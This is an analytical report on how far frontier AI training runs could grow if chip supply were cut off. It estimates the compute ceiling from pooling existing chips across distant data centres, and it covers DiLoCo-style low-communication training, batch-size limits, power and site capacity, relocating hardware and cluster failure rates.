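The formula for training compute turns these counts into an upper limit. Suppose a run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and achieves 35% utilisation. This is between the 30% that Epoch AI uses in one of its examples and the 40% in the earlier calculation for 100,000 H100s. Each H100e then contributes

10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP.

Multiplying by the number of chips gives the ceiling for each way of pooling them:

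| Chips in the run | H100e | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years of trend at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 4.5 × 10^27 | 9 | 1.4 |
| All chips used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 5.3 × 10^27 | 11 | 1.5 |
| All chips used by the five developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 37 | 2.2 |
| All running chips, end of 2025 | 16 million | 4.8 × 10^28 | 97 | 2.8 |
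| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 6.0 × 10^28 | 121 | 3.0 |

At this speed, the 20 million H100e could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 20 hours. But a run that used all of them for 100 days would be only as large as three more years of growth at the past rate would make it. The five developers could achieve more than two of those years of growth by combining all their chips, and a single site could provide almost a year and a half.

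The result depends on the logarithm of the multiplier, so even large errors in the estimated stock hardly change it. If the true stock were 1.5 times larger or smaller, the result would move by a quarter of a year. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would double the peak speed and add at most 0.4 years, probably less, because faster calculation makes it harder to keep the chips fully used.

The choice of comparison matters more. The table compares chips from the end of 2025 or later with a run from July 2025. For a cutoff in December 2026, the appropriate stock is the roughly 40 million H100e now running, which could do 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. If the largest run so far used 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, this ceiling is about 85 times as large, equal to 2.8 years of growth. If the largest run has kept to the trend and reached 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling is only 25 times as large, equal to two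 years of growth. The stock has more than doubled in a year, but the ratio of the ceiling to the largest run has probably fallen.

All of these are upper bounds because they assume that every chip joins the same run, that the distance between sites doesn't slow training, that every site has enough power, and that nobody needs the chips for experiments or for serving users. Each assumption is false to some degree, and correcting them lowers the multiplier, though a longer run would raise it.

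### Why the gap was closing

Since 2020 the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, faster than the installed stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, and the stock of all AI chips tripled in 2025.

The ratio of the ceiling to the largest run therefore fell every year, by a factor of about 2.2 if runs grew fivefold and the stock 2.3-fold. If the ratio was about 100 in 2025, those rates imply that it was several thousand in 2020. A cutoff in 2020 would have left developers far more room to enlarge their runs with existing chips than a cutoff now would. If the stock instead triples each year while runs still grow fivefold, the ratio falls by a factor of only 5/3 a year, and a ratio of 120 would reach 1 after a little over nine years. The largest run would then use every chip in the world for 100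 days.

Growth in training runs would have to slow well before that, because no developer has access to the whole stock. A developer with a tenth of it starts from a ratio of about 12, and its runs would need all its chips in under five years, even if it used them only for training. To keep scaling for longer, it would need a larger share of the world's chips, and the leading developers have been increasing their shares. OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 390,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about fourfold each year. Its spending on compute is still growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

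Epoch AI illustrates how long AI developers can keep expanding their compute faster than the world's total stock grows. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings each year while the total stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If three other developers expand in the same way, the chips held by everyone else run out sooner.

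After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the stock. To keep the stock growing fourfold a year, companies would have to more than double their capital spending every year, even allowing for cheaper computing. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would be $4 trillion in 2029 and $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

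### Growth without a cutoff

Even if Taiwan's factories keep running, training compute is unlikely to grow fivefold a year for much longer. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year since 2023. Sales of computing power have therefore been growing about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). If that continues, the growth of the installed stock will settle towards the same rate.

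Longer lead times are another reason to expect a slowdown. The lead time runs from planning a new model to releasing it, including any construction the model requires. A developer that needs a few thousand chips can rent them almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and a data centre for hundreds of thousands normally takes one to two years. Once the cost reaches around $300 billion, existing factories may be unable to supply enough chips, and a new factory takes four to five years to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

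The delays matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion in one step. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. If each step takes longer than the last, investors also wait longer for the evidence they need to make the next decision. When Epoch AI made this argument, it estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay it until around 2035.

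The slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's spending, which has since grown faster than 2.2-fold a year. Lead times can also be shorter than usual: SpaceXAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, and Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add only four months. Epoch AI is still confident that growth will slow, and the limit on spending also suggests that it will. It also expected that developers could keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for one or two more years by using a larger share of their compute for training.

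A reasonable baseline is therefore two more years of fivefold growth a year, followed by 2.5-fold growth a year. After five years the largest run would be about 390 times its present size, compared with 3,125 times if fivefold growth continued throughout.

Even if spending stops growing after 2026, the baseline is still very different from a frozen stock. If sales reach 33 million H100e in 2026, better chips alone would raise them to about 50 million in 2027, and the stock would nearly double that year. On this slower baseline, a 120-fold increase in the largest run would take 3.7 years instead of 3.0.

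## Can data centres far apart train one model together?

A 100-day training run on all the AI chips now in use would reach about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP if the distance between sites didn't reduce efficiency. But chips that train one model have to exchange results throughout the run, and the largest site holds less than 4% of the world's total AI chip capacity. How much efficiency the run would lose depends on what the chips exchange and how often.

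### What the chips exchange

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, which in a large run contains tens of millions of tokens. They use it to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the loss. They then adjust the parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. A frontier run would take a single chip thousands of years, so developers divide the work among many chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to do this.

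In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and a different share of the batch. Each group independently computes a gradient for its share. Once per step, the groups exchange and average their gradients so that every replica makes the same change.

Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer of the model. Each chip multiplies only its own part, and the chips have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications. In a model with 120 layers and two multiplications per layer, one training step needs at least 480 exchanges, one after another, because the data passes through the layers forwards and then backwards. Inside a data centre, where each exchange typically takes 9 microseconds, they take about 4 milliseconds in total. A signal needs 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of optical fibre, so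 over that distance the same exchanges would take at least 2.4 seconds, even with unlimited bandwidth.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few successive layers of the model and passes its results to the next group. If the whole batch moved through together, only one group would be working at a time, so developers split the batch into m smaller pieces and feed them in one by one. With p groups, the chips are then idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time, or 11% with 8 groups and 56 pieces. Messages pass only between neighbouring groups, and keeping more pieces in progress can hide longer delays. The traffic is still heavy. If a batch has 60 million tokens and each token is represented by 10,000 16-bit numbers, almost 10 terabits cross each boundary in each direction at every training step.

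Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. The model sends each token to only a few of them. Expert parallelism places a layer's experts on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips in every layer, and this method also works best over short distances.

Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B's training run used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, which required 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. To train across distant sites, a developer would normally keep tensor and expert parallelism within each site and use data parallelism between sites.

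### One gradient exchange

Consider a model with a trillion parameters and two sites that each hold a replica. If the gradient uses 16 bits per parameter, its size is

10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 16 terabits.

Each site sends its gradient while it receives the other's. The exchange takes 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second (Tbit/s) in each direction, and 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The signal's travel time adds little in either case.

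Suppose the calculations for one step take 5 seconds and the chips then wait for the exchange to finish. With the faster link, they calculate for 5 of every 6.6 seconds, or 76% of the time. With the slower link, this falls to 5 of every 165 seconds, or 3%. The real loss can be smaller, because the gradient for the last layers is ready before the rest and the sites can start sending it early. That helps a lot when an exchange takes 1.6 seconds but very little when it takes 160.

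The sites could also exchange results less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the chips would wait 160 seconds for the slower link after every 500 seconds of calculation. They would be busy 76% of the time, the same as with a link a hundred times faster. But the replicas would differ between exchanges, and a developer would need a way to merge them without harming the model.

### DiLoCo and its successors

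The best-known way is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All replicas start with the same parameters, θ. Each takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, without contact with the others. Replica i ends with slightly different parameters, θ_i, and the difference

Δ_i = θ − θ_i

summarises everything it learned in those H steps. The sites average these differences over all replicas and treat the average as if it were a gradient. An "outer" optimiser uses it to update θ. This optimiser has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of its previous updates, and it produces better models than simply averaging the parameters. All replicas then start again from the new θ.

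Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how this affects quality. They trained models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters both conventionally and with DiLoCo, merging the DiLoCo replicas every 30 steps. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 0.2% lower than that of conventional training with two replicas and 0.3% higher with four. With eight replicas, its loss was 3.9% higher at 35 million parameters but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion, the largest size they tried with eight.

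Loss falls slowly with compute, so those small percentages correspond to larger differences in compute. By the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to their conventional runs, offsetting a 1.1% higher loss takes about 25% more compute, and offsetting 0.3% takes about 6%. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) interprets the same experiments less favourably, equating eight replicas with a 1.5-fold cut in training compute and extrapolating to a sixfold cut at 10,000. By the same rule, 100 replicas would mean a cut of about 2.5-fold.

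The penalty may be smaller for frontier models, because it shrank as the tested models grew. But with four replicas it stopped shrinking at the largest sizes. It was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2% at 4 billion and 0.3% at 10 billion. Nobody has published a test with a hundred replicas of a frontier model.

DiLoCo merges the data centres' copies of the model only once every H steps, which divides the total traffic by H, but each merge sends its data in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, splits the parameters into fragments and merges one fragment at a time while training continues. According to Epoch AI, infrequent merging, this overlap and 4-bit numbers together reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold. Splitting the parameters seems to be essential. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without splitting on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and training broke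 down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and 500 with another.

In both versions, a slow or broken site can still delay all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, removes that problem by letting each site train at its own pace. A central program collects fragments from the sites that are ready, waiting briefly for slower ones if there is time. It merges the fragments, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A site that has dropped out can rejoin by copying the current model from another site.

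This would be valuable in a pooled run, because chips fail often. If each chip failed once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million would have a failure every 26 seconds. In the Google team's simulation, one tightly synchronised cluster of that size did useful work only 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time. As a rule of thumb, dividing the chips into M groups reduces the losses to those of a single cluster M times smaller. By that rule, 20 million chips in 64 groups would do useful work about 80% of the time.

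The quality of the models barely changed. A conventionally trained model with 5 billion parameters averaged 70.1% on text benchmarks, and its decoupled counterpart averaged 69.8%. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a further test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links between the regions carried only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation.

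### Compression and training over the internet

Developers can also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections with a method called SparseLoCo. The method divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes from each. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Each participant keeps most of what it has not sent and adds it to the next round's changes, so small changes are mostly delayed rather than lost.

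The participants exchanged these messages once every 30 steps. Each round took 20 minutes of calculation and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, reached 82% with a 10-billion-parameter model, although its participants merged their replicas only every 100 steps.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% compared with Llama 2's 84.3%. These scores show that the method can produce a useful model, but not how much distance hurt its performance, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and developers have since learned to select better training text.

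The run was also small. On average, about 17 participants with at least eight GPUs each contributed to a round. Training the model's 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on the common rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Grok 4 used about a thousand times more.

Even pipeline parallelism can work over the internet. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters, each holding only part of it. This method works better for larger models, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation.

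Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training at frontier scale over the public internet was technically feasible, but that organisers were unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade. The largest runs of this kind had been growing about 20-fold a year from a very low base. To gauge how large they could get, Epoch AI looked at two other networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, could at its peak have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and that much money would buy an AI site capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still less than Colossus 2 alone could do in 100 days. After a cutoff, the public internet would be useful mainly for connecting small sites that lack dedicated fibre.

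### A run across 23 sites

Large companies can lay their own fibre between data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run that uses 10 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as all Nvidia's AI chips could draw at the end of 2024. The run is spread across 23 sites next to existing gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

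The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, equal to about 9 million H100e, or almost a quarter of the chips now running. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, they could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training used. Epoch AI imagines using that compute to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active per token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

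Epoch AI assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps. For the run to finish in 100 days, each step can take up to 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI aims to synchronise in 0.25 seconds, about 5% of the step. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits. Links of 6 petabits per second can send it in 0.19 seconds, and the signal needs another 0.024 seconds to travel round the ring, which keeps the total within the target. Even if the chips sat idle during synchronisation, the run would take only about five days longer.

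No existing long-distance cable comes close to that speed. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200 Tbit/s, a thirtieth of that. But the connection would cost less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding chips. Epoch AI puts the installed fibre at $290 million and the network switches at $120 million, a total of $410 million.

A cutoff would probably make the switches harder to get, since the fastest ones also contain leading-edge chips. But the plan needs only about 5,500 switches, and companies could take that many from existing networks. Getting permits for new cables across many states might cause a longer delay. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points to the large amount of unused "dark fibre" already in the ground, which could shorten that delay.

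Epoch AI's study assumes that developers can already coordinate the chips within each site, so it is evidence only about the effect of distance between sites. It considers at most a couple of dozen sites, because a network of more than a thousand would need a different design. The world's chips are spread across more sites than the study considers, since the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold only 44% of the total.

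### What companies have done

Google has trained across several data centres since at least its first Gemini models. According to *multicluster training*, a page that collects company statements on the subject, Google connected groups of 4,096 TPUs within and between data centres, put a copy of the model in each group, and synchronised the groups at every training step. It later split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, which Epoch AI believes were close together.

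OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, but it has not published the distances between them. In the best public test over a long distance, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 km apart in 2025. AIgazine reports that the training ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site. That agrees with the arithmetic above, since the two sites need to exchange little data for the amount of computation they do.

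Microsoft is building such links on a larger scale. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the Fairwater data centres in those two places as parts of one system that can run a single job. The network between sites can carry up to 400 Tbit/s. A single link with all of that capacity could send the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in 0.04 seconds. Sending the gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's example would take about 2.9 seconds, which is too slow for a 4.8-second step unless most of the exchange overlaps with calculation.

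It is less clear how often companies use these links to train one model. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the network as a way to allocate many kinds of work among the Fairwater sites, so different sites may be doing different jobs. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it trains frontier models with a new network protocol at both Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater sites, but this does not establish that a single run has spanned them. Google's four-region run in 2026 did cross long distances, but its model was tiny by frontier standards.

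Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites. Each site can generate the model's attempts at problems using a copy that is a few steps out of date, and send back only text and scores. The start-up Prime Intellect did this over the internet with a 32-billion-parameter model, and generating the attempts took about four times as much compute as the training updates. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of frontier training, more of that training can be done at remote sites.

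### Why more bandwidth is not enough

Adding sites to a data-parallel run helps only if each batch has enough data to divide among them. A developer can enlarge the batch, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction for the next change to the model's weights, and more data makes the estimate more precise. Once it is precise enough, further data adds almost nothing. The batch size at which this starts to happen is called the critical batch size.

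Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from 2018 for the improvement in loss from one step:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + b_c/b),

where b is the batch size and b_c its critical value. The number of steps needed is then proportional to 1 + b_c/b, and the total amount of data to b + b_c. At b = b_c, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps. With a batch ten times larger, it takes 1.1 times the minimum. The larger batch has cut the number of steps by 45%, but the run now needs 5.5 times as much data and compute.

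The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data, which helps large runs. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that this growth follows a power law, which Epoch AI describes as roughly a square root. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) confirms that the growth comes almost entirely from the amount of data rather than the size of the model. DiLoCo also helps by allowing larger batches. In experiments by Charles and colleagues, the best total batch size grew roughly with the cube root of the number of replicas, so eight replicas could use a batch about twice as large as one replica could.

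Even so, larger runs need more steps. Developers usually increase data and parameters in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the data. If the batch grows with the square root of the data, so does the number of steps, which therefore grows with the fourth root of compute. A run with 100 times the compute would then need about 3.2 times as many steps. To finish in the same time, it would have to complete each step about 3.2 times as fast, because the steps must run one after another however many chips are used.

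The 23-site plan depends heavily on its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which is an extrapolation far beyond the 63 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Another published fit, by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, gives only about 280 million tokens for the same amount of data. With that smaller batch, each step would have to finish in 1.2 seconds, and the same synchronisation time per step would add 18% to the run instead of 5%.

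Shorter steps also make the chips within each site less efficient. If more chips share a step, each gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only 3d² numbers to or from memory, so as d shrinks, the number of operations falls faster than the amount of data moved. Below about 900 rows, an H100 using 8-bit numbers spends more time moving data than calculating.

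Taking all this into account, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that efficiency would begin to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a run of three months. It put an absolute limit, which it calls the latency wall, at about 2 × 10^31. The wall comes from the same delays that keep tensor parallelism within a single site. A model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens, so with batch size B it needs 20N/B steps. Each step contains at least four exchanges per layer. If a run lasts t seconds and each exchange takes s seconds, the largest possible model has

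N = t × B / (80 × layers × s).

With three months, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds, N is about 400 trillion, and training a model of that size takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. In practice, the batch and the number of layers would both grow with the model, but Epoch AI expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

Epoch AI's main estimate is that training efficiency starts to fall at 2 × 10^28 FLOP. A 100-day run on all the chips now running would be six times that size, but less than a hundredth of the size set by the latency wall. The point at which efficiency starts to fall depends heavily on how fast the batch can grow. With the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues found, Epoch AI's model puts that point at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, 25 times more than all the chips now running could do in 100 days. Research on batch sizes published since Epoch AI's estimate supports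 the faster growth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also found that extending the fastest links beyond a single server moves the point to about 10^30 FLOP, and Nvidia now sells racks in which such links join 72 GPUs.

The threshold of 2 × 10^28 therefore looks too pessimistic, although all these figures come from a theoretical model that nobody has tested at such scales. By the formula above, doubling the length of the run, t, also doubles the largest possible N and, since compute grows with N², quadruples the maximum compute.

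### Rival owners

Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates many sites, and decentralised training, in which many parties contribute chips without central control. Everything Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have done is of the first kind. A run on most of the world's chips would need competing companies to cooperate.

Data parallelism makes it awkward for competitors to pool their chips, because every site holds a complete copy of the model. If OpenAI and Google each supplied half the chips, each could keep the full model. They would also have to reveal much of what they know about training, and agree on a design, the training data and how to divide the profits. Each might reasonably prefer a smaller model of its own to a larger one that its main competitor also has.

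There are technical protections against theft and sabotage. In Agora's design, no participant ever has the whole model. Strangers could join the Covenant-72B training run, where a checking program tested whether each contribution reduced the loss before including it. But these are small experiments, and they don't give rivals a reason to cooperate.

Renting is simpler. A tenant can join leased sites to its own and keep control of the run, and Anthropic already leases Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI. After a cutoff, chip owners would have to judge whether they could earn more by renting out their chips or by using them. A government could also order companies to pool their chips, most plausibly in wartime. It would have the most power over chips on its own territory, and about 72% of the world's total are in the United States.

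### How much pooling could add

A 100-day run using all 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2 would reach 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, close to the past trend's projection for the largest run in December 2026. The table compares this run with runs on three larger pools. It assumes that 40 million H100e are running and that each developer's share is the same as at the end of 2025.

| Chips in the pool | H100e | Multiple of Colossus 2 | Assumed efficiency | Multiplier | Years of trend at g = 5 |
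|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading developer (11%) | 4.4 million | 2.9 | 80–95% | 2.3–2.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Five leading developers (38%) | 15 million | 10 | 60–90% | 6–9 | 1.1–1.4 |
| All chips in the United States (72%) | 29 million | 19 | 40–70% | 8–13 | 1.3–1.6 |

Efficiency here is relative to a single site and accounts for waiting, failures and any loss in model quality. The percentages are judgements. One developer could probably connect its main sites with fast fibre, so its losses should be close to the 5% in Epoch AI's study, plus some from failures. A national pool would include hundreds of small sites with slower links. Its lower figure of 40% matches the 2.5-fold penalty that Epoch AI's rule implies for 100 replicas.

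The division of chips among rival developers limits the size of a training run more than the distance between data centres does. Even at the low end of its efficiency range, a joint run by the five developers would be more than twice as large as any run one of them could do alone. If developers already spread their largest runs over several sites, they have already made part of the gain a single developer can get from linking its own data centres.

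Pooling chips across data centres could plausibly make the largest training run about 2.5 to 10 times bigger, equivalent to 0.6 to 1.4 years of growth at the rate before the cutoff. A single developer could reach the low end with chips it already controls. The high end would require a merger of rival projects, very large leases or a government order. Both figures assume that every chip in the pool is available for training, although many now serve users.

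## Would electricity and site size limit a pooled run?

Linking chips where they are already installed requires no new power plants, because the chips already have electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan relies on the same idea and spreads its run over 23 sites. Moving chips into one larger site is harder, because that site needs enough power, cooling and floor space, as well as racks that suit the chips.

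Linking sites does create one electrical problem, because chips in a synchronised training run often pause together. Chips that serve users start and stop at different moments, so their combined demand is fairly smooth. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training those models, reports that a run on 16,384 GPUs could instantly change a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. A million GPUs pausing together could produce a swing of around a gigawatt. The sites would rarely all pause at once if each trained at its own pace, as in Decoupled DiLoCo.

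### The largest sites

The usual measure of a site's size is its IT power, the electricity that its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November:

| Site | IT power now (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
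| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 | under 1,531 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | under 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | under 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | under 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |

About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40% to a site's peak demand.

A new gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power. Existing buildings can save time. SpaceXAI set up the first phase of Colossus 1 quickly partly because it used a former Electrolux factory, as BOND notes. But if a company started a gigawatt site on the day of a cutoff, training runs on the old trend would have grown 25-fold before the site opened.

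No single site could hold all the world's AI chips. At roughly 1 kW per H100e, the 40 million H100e now running need about 40 GW, almost 18 times the planned power capacity of Fairwater Wisconsin. For comparison, 30 GW is 5% of the average load on the US grid and 90% of the load on Britain's (Epoch AI, 2025). A run on more than a few million H100e would have to span several sites.

### From a shortage of power to a shortage of chips

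Chips and powered buildings are both scarce. Nvidia has indicated that supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that chips might be sitting in inventory because the data centres for them were not ready. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, blames such delays on shortages of equipment and labour and on slow permits. Some suppliers now avoid the need for new buildings. The chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled racks that fit into existing sites, according to Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*.

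After a cutoff, chips would quickly become the only serious shortage. They would stop arriving within a quarter or two, while builders could keep finishing power lines, generators and halls that they had started up to two years earlier. If the five largest planned sites in the table reach their full size, they will add roughly 5 to 7 GW of IT power, and almost all of that added power would be spare.

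Owners might not finish every site. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going on computing equipment and $14 billion on everything else. An owner who had already spent most of the $14 billion would probably finish the site and look for chips to fill it, but one who had only cleared the land would probably stop. Local opposition could also shrink the surplus. *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing* (Sean, 2026) cites a UBS estimate that about 30% of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028 is at risk of a pause.

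Spare power would support less additional computing without new chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year, so computing per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 40% a year. That improvement would stop after a cutoff. A company with an empty hall could fill it only with chips from older sites, and most of those chips need more electricity for the same work.

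### Moving half a million chips

Suppose a company wants to move 500,000 H100s from many small sites into one large one. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip, so the new site needs

500,000 × 1.3 kW = 650 MW

of IT power, or about 850 MW with cooling. That is slightly more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. New Carlisle's planned expansion of 888 MW would be large enough, but Colossus 2's, at 585 MW, would hold only 450,000 of the chips. Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million H100e on 946 MW, or 0.63 kW for each, because its newer chips do about twice as much computing per watt as an H100.

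The hall must also suit the equipment. Roland Berger's *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026) distinguishes getting electricity to a site from delivering it to dense racks and removing the heat. According to TechNewsWorld, cabinets of GPUs draw 30 to 60 kW each, and a hall built only five years ago may not be able to support them. The chips in this example would fill between 11,000 and 22,000 such cabinets. Many H100 servers use air cooling, while the newest halls use liquid cooling for racks that draw over 100 kW. A hall designed for the newest racks may have plenty of electricity but too little floor space or airflow for older machines with the same total computing power.

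The company could choose a site for its power supply alone, because distance from users would hardly matter. Models take far longer to process a request than data takes to cross the globe, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

The move would take months. Epoch AI assumes that a new building needs 150 days between the completion of its roof and its first operation, for interior work, racks and networking. It also estimates that SpaceXAI added about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 2 between mid-January and early April 2026. At that rate, installing 500,000 H100e would also take about five months, although the older chips would take more work because each provides less computing power. The company might keep each chip offline for only two months if it prepared the hall first and moved the chips in batches.

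At 35% utilisation, 500,000 H100s do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Two months offline costs 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the training compute of Grok 4, and five months costs 2.3 × 10^27. In return, the chips join a single cluster and no longer lose efficiency to slow links. If they would run at a fraction e of single-site efficiency when left in place, and the move takes D days, the company breaks even after T days, where

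e × T = T − D, so T = D / (1 − e).

| Efficiency if the chips stay where they are | Break-even if offline for 60 days | Break-even if offline for 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,200 days | 3,000 days |
| 80% | 300 days | 750 days |
| 50% | 120 days | 300 days |

These times are counted from the first day of the move. A developer with fast fibre between its large sites should leave its chips in place, since even a two-month move would take more than three years to yield a net gain. Moving could make sense if the chips are scattered over small, poorly connected sites and the company plans a long run. Adding the 500,000 chips to a site with 1.5 million H100e would make the largest single-site run a third bigger, equal to about 0.2 years of growth at the old rate of fivefold a year.

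Companies can often get the same result by moving work instead of hardware. A developer could move a large site's existing work to smaller sites and use the freed chips for training. Developers can also get more chips without moving servers by leasing them in place, as Anthropic does at Colossus 1.

### Why larger clusters stop more often

In ordinary synchronised training, one faulty chip can stop all the others. If each chip causes an interruption every h hours on average, a cluster of N chips is interrupted every h/N hours on average, so ten times as many chips means interruptions ten times as often.

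The best-known record of interruptions comes from the training of the largest Llama 3 model. In 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours, and about 78% of them had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. The run still spent over 90% of its time on useful training, and automatic systems handled all but three of the serious problems.

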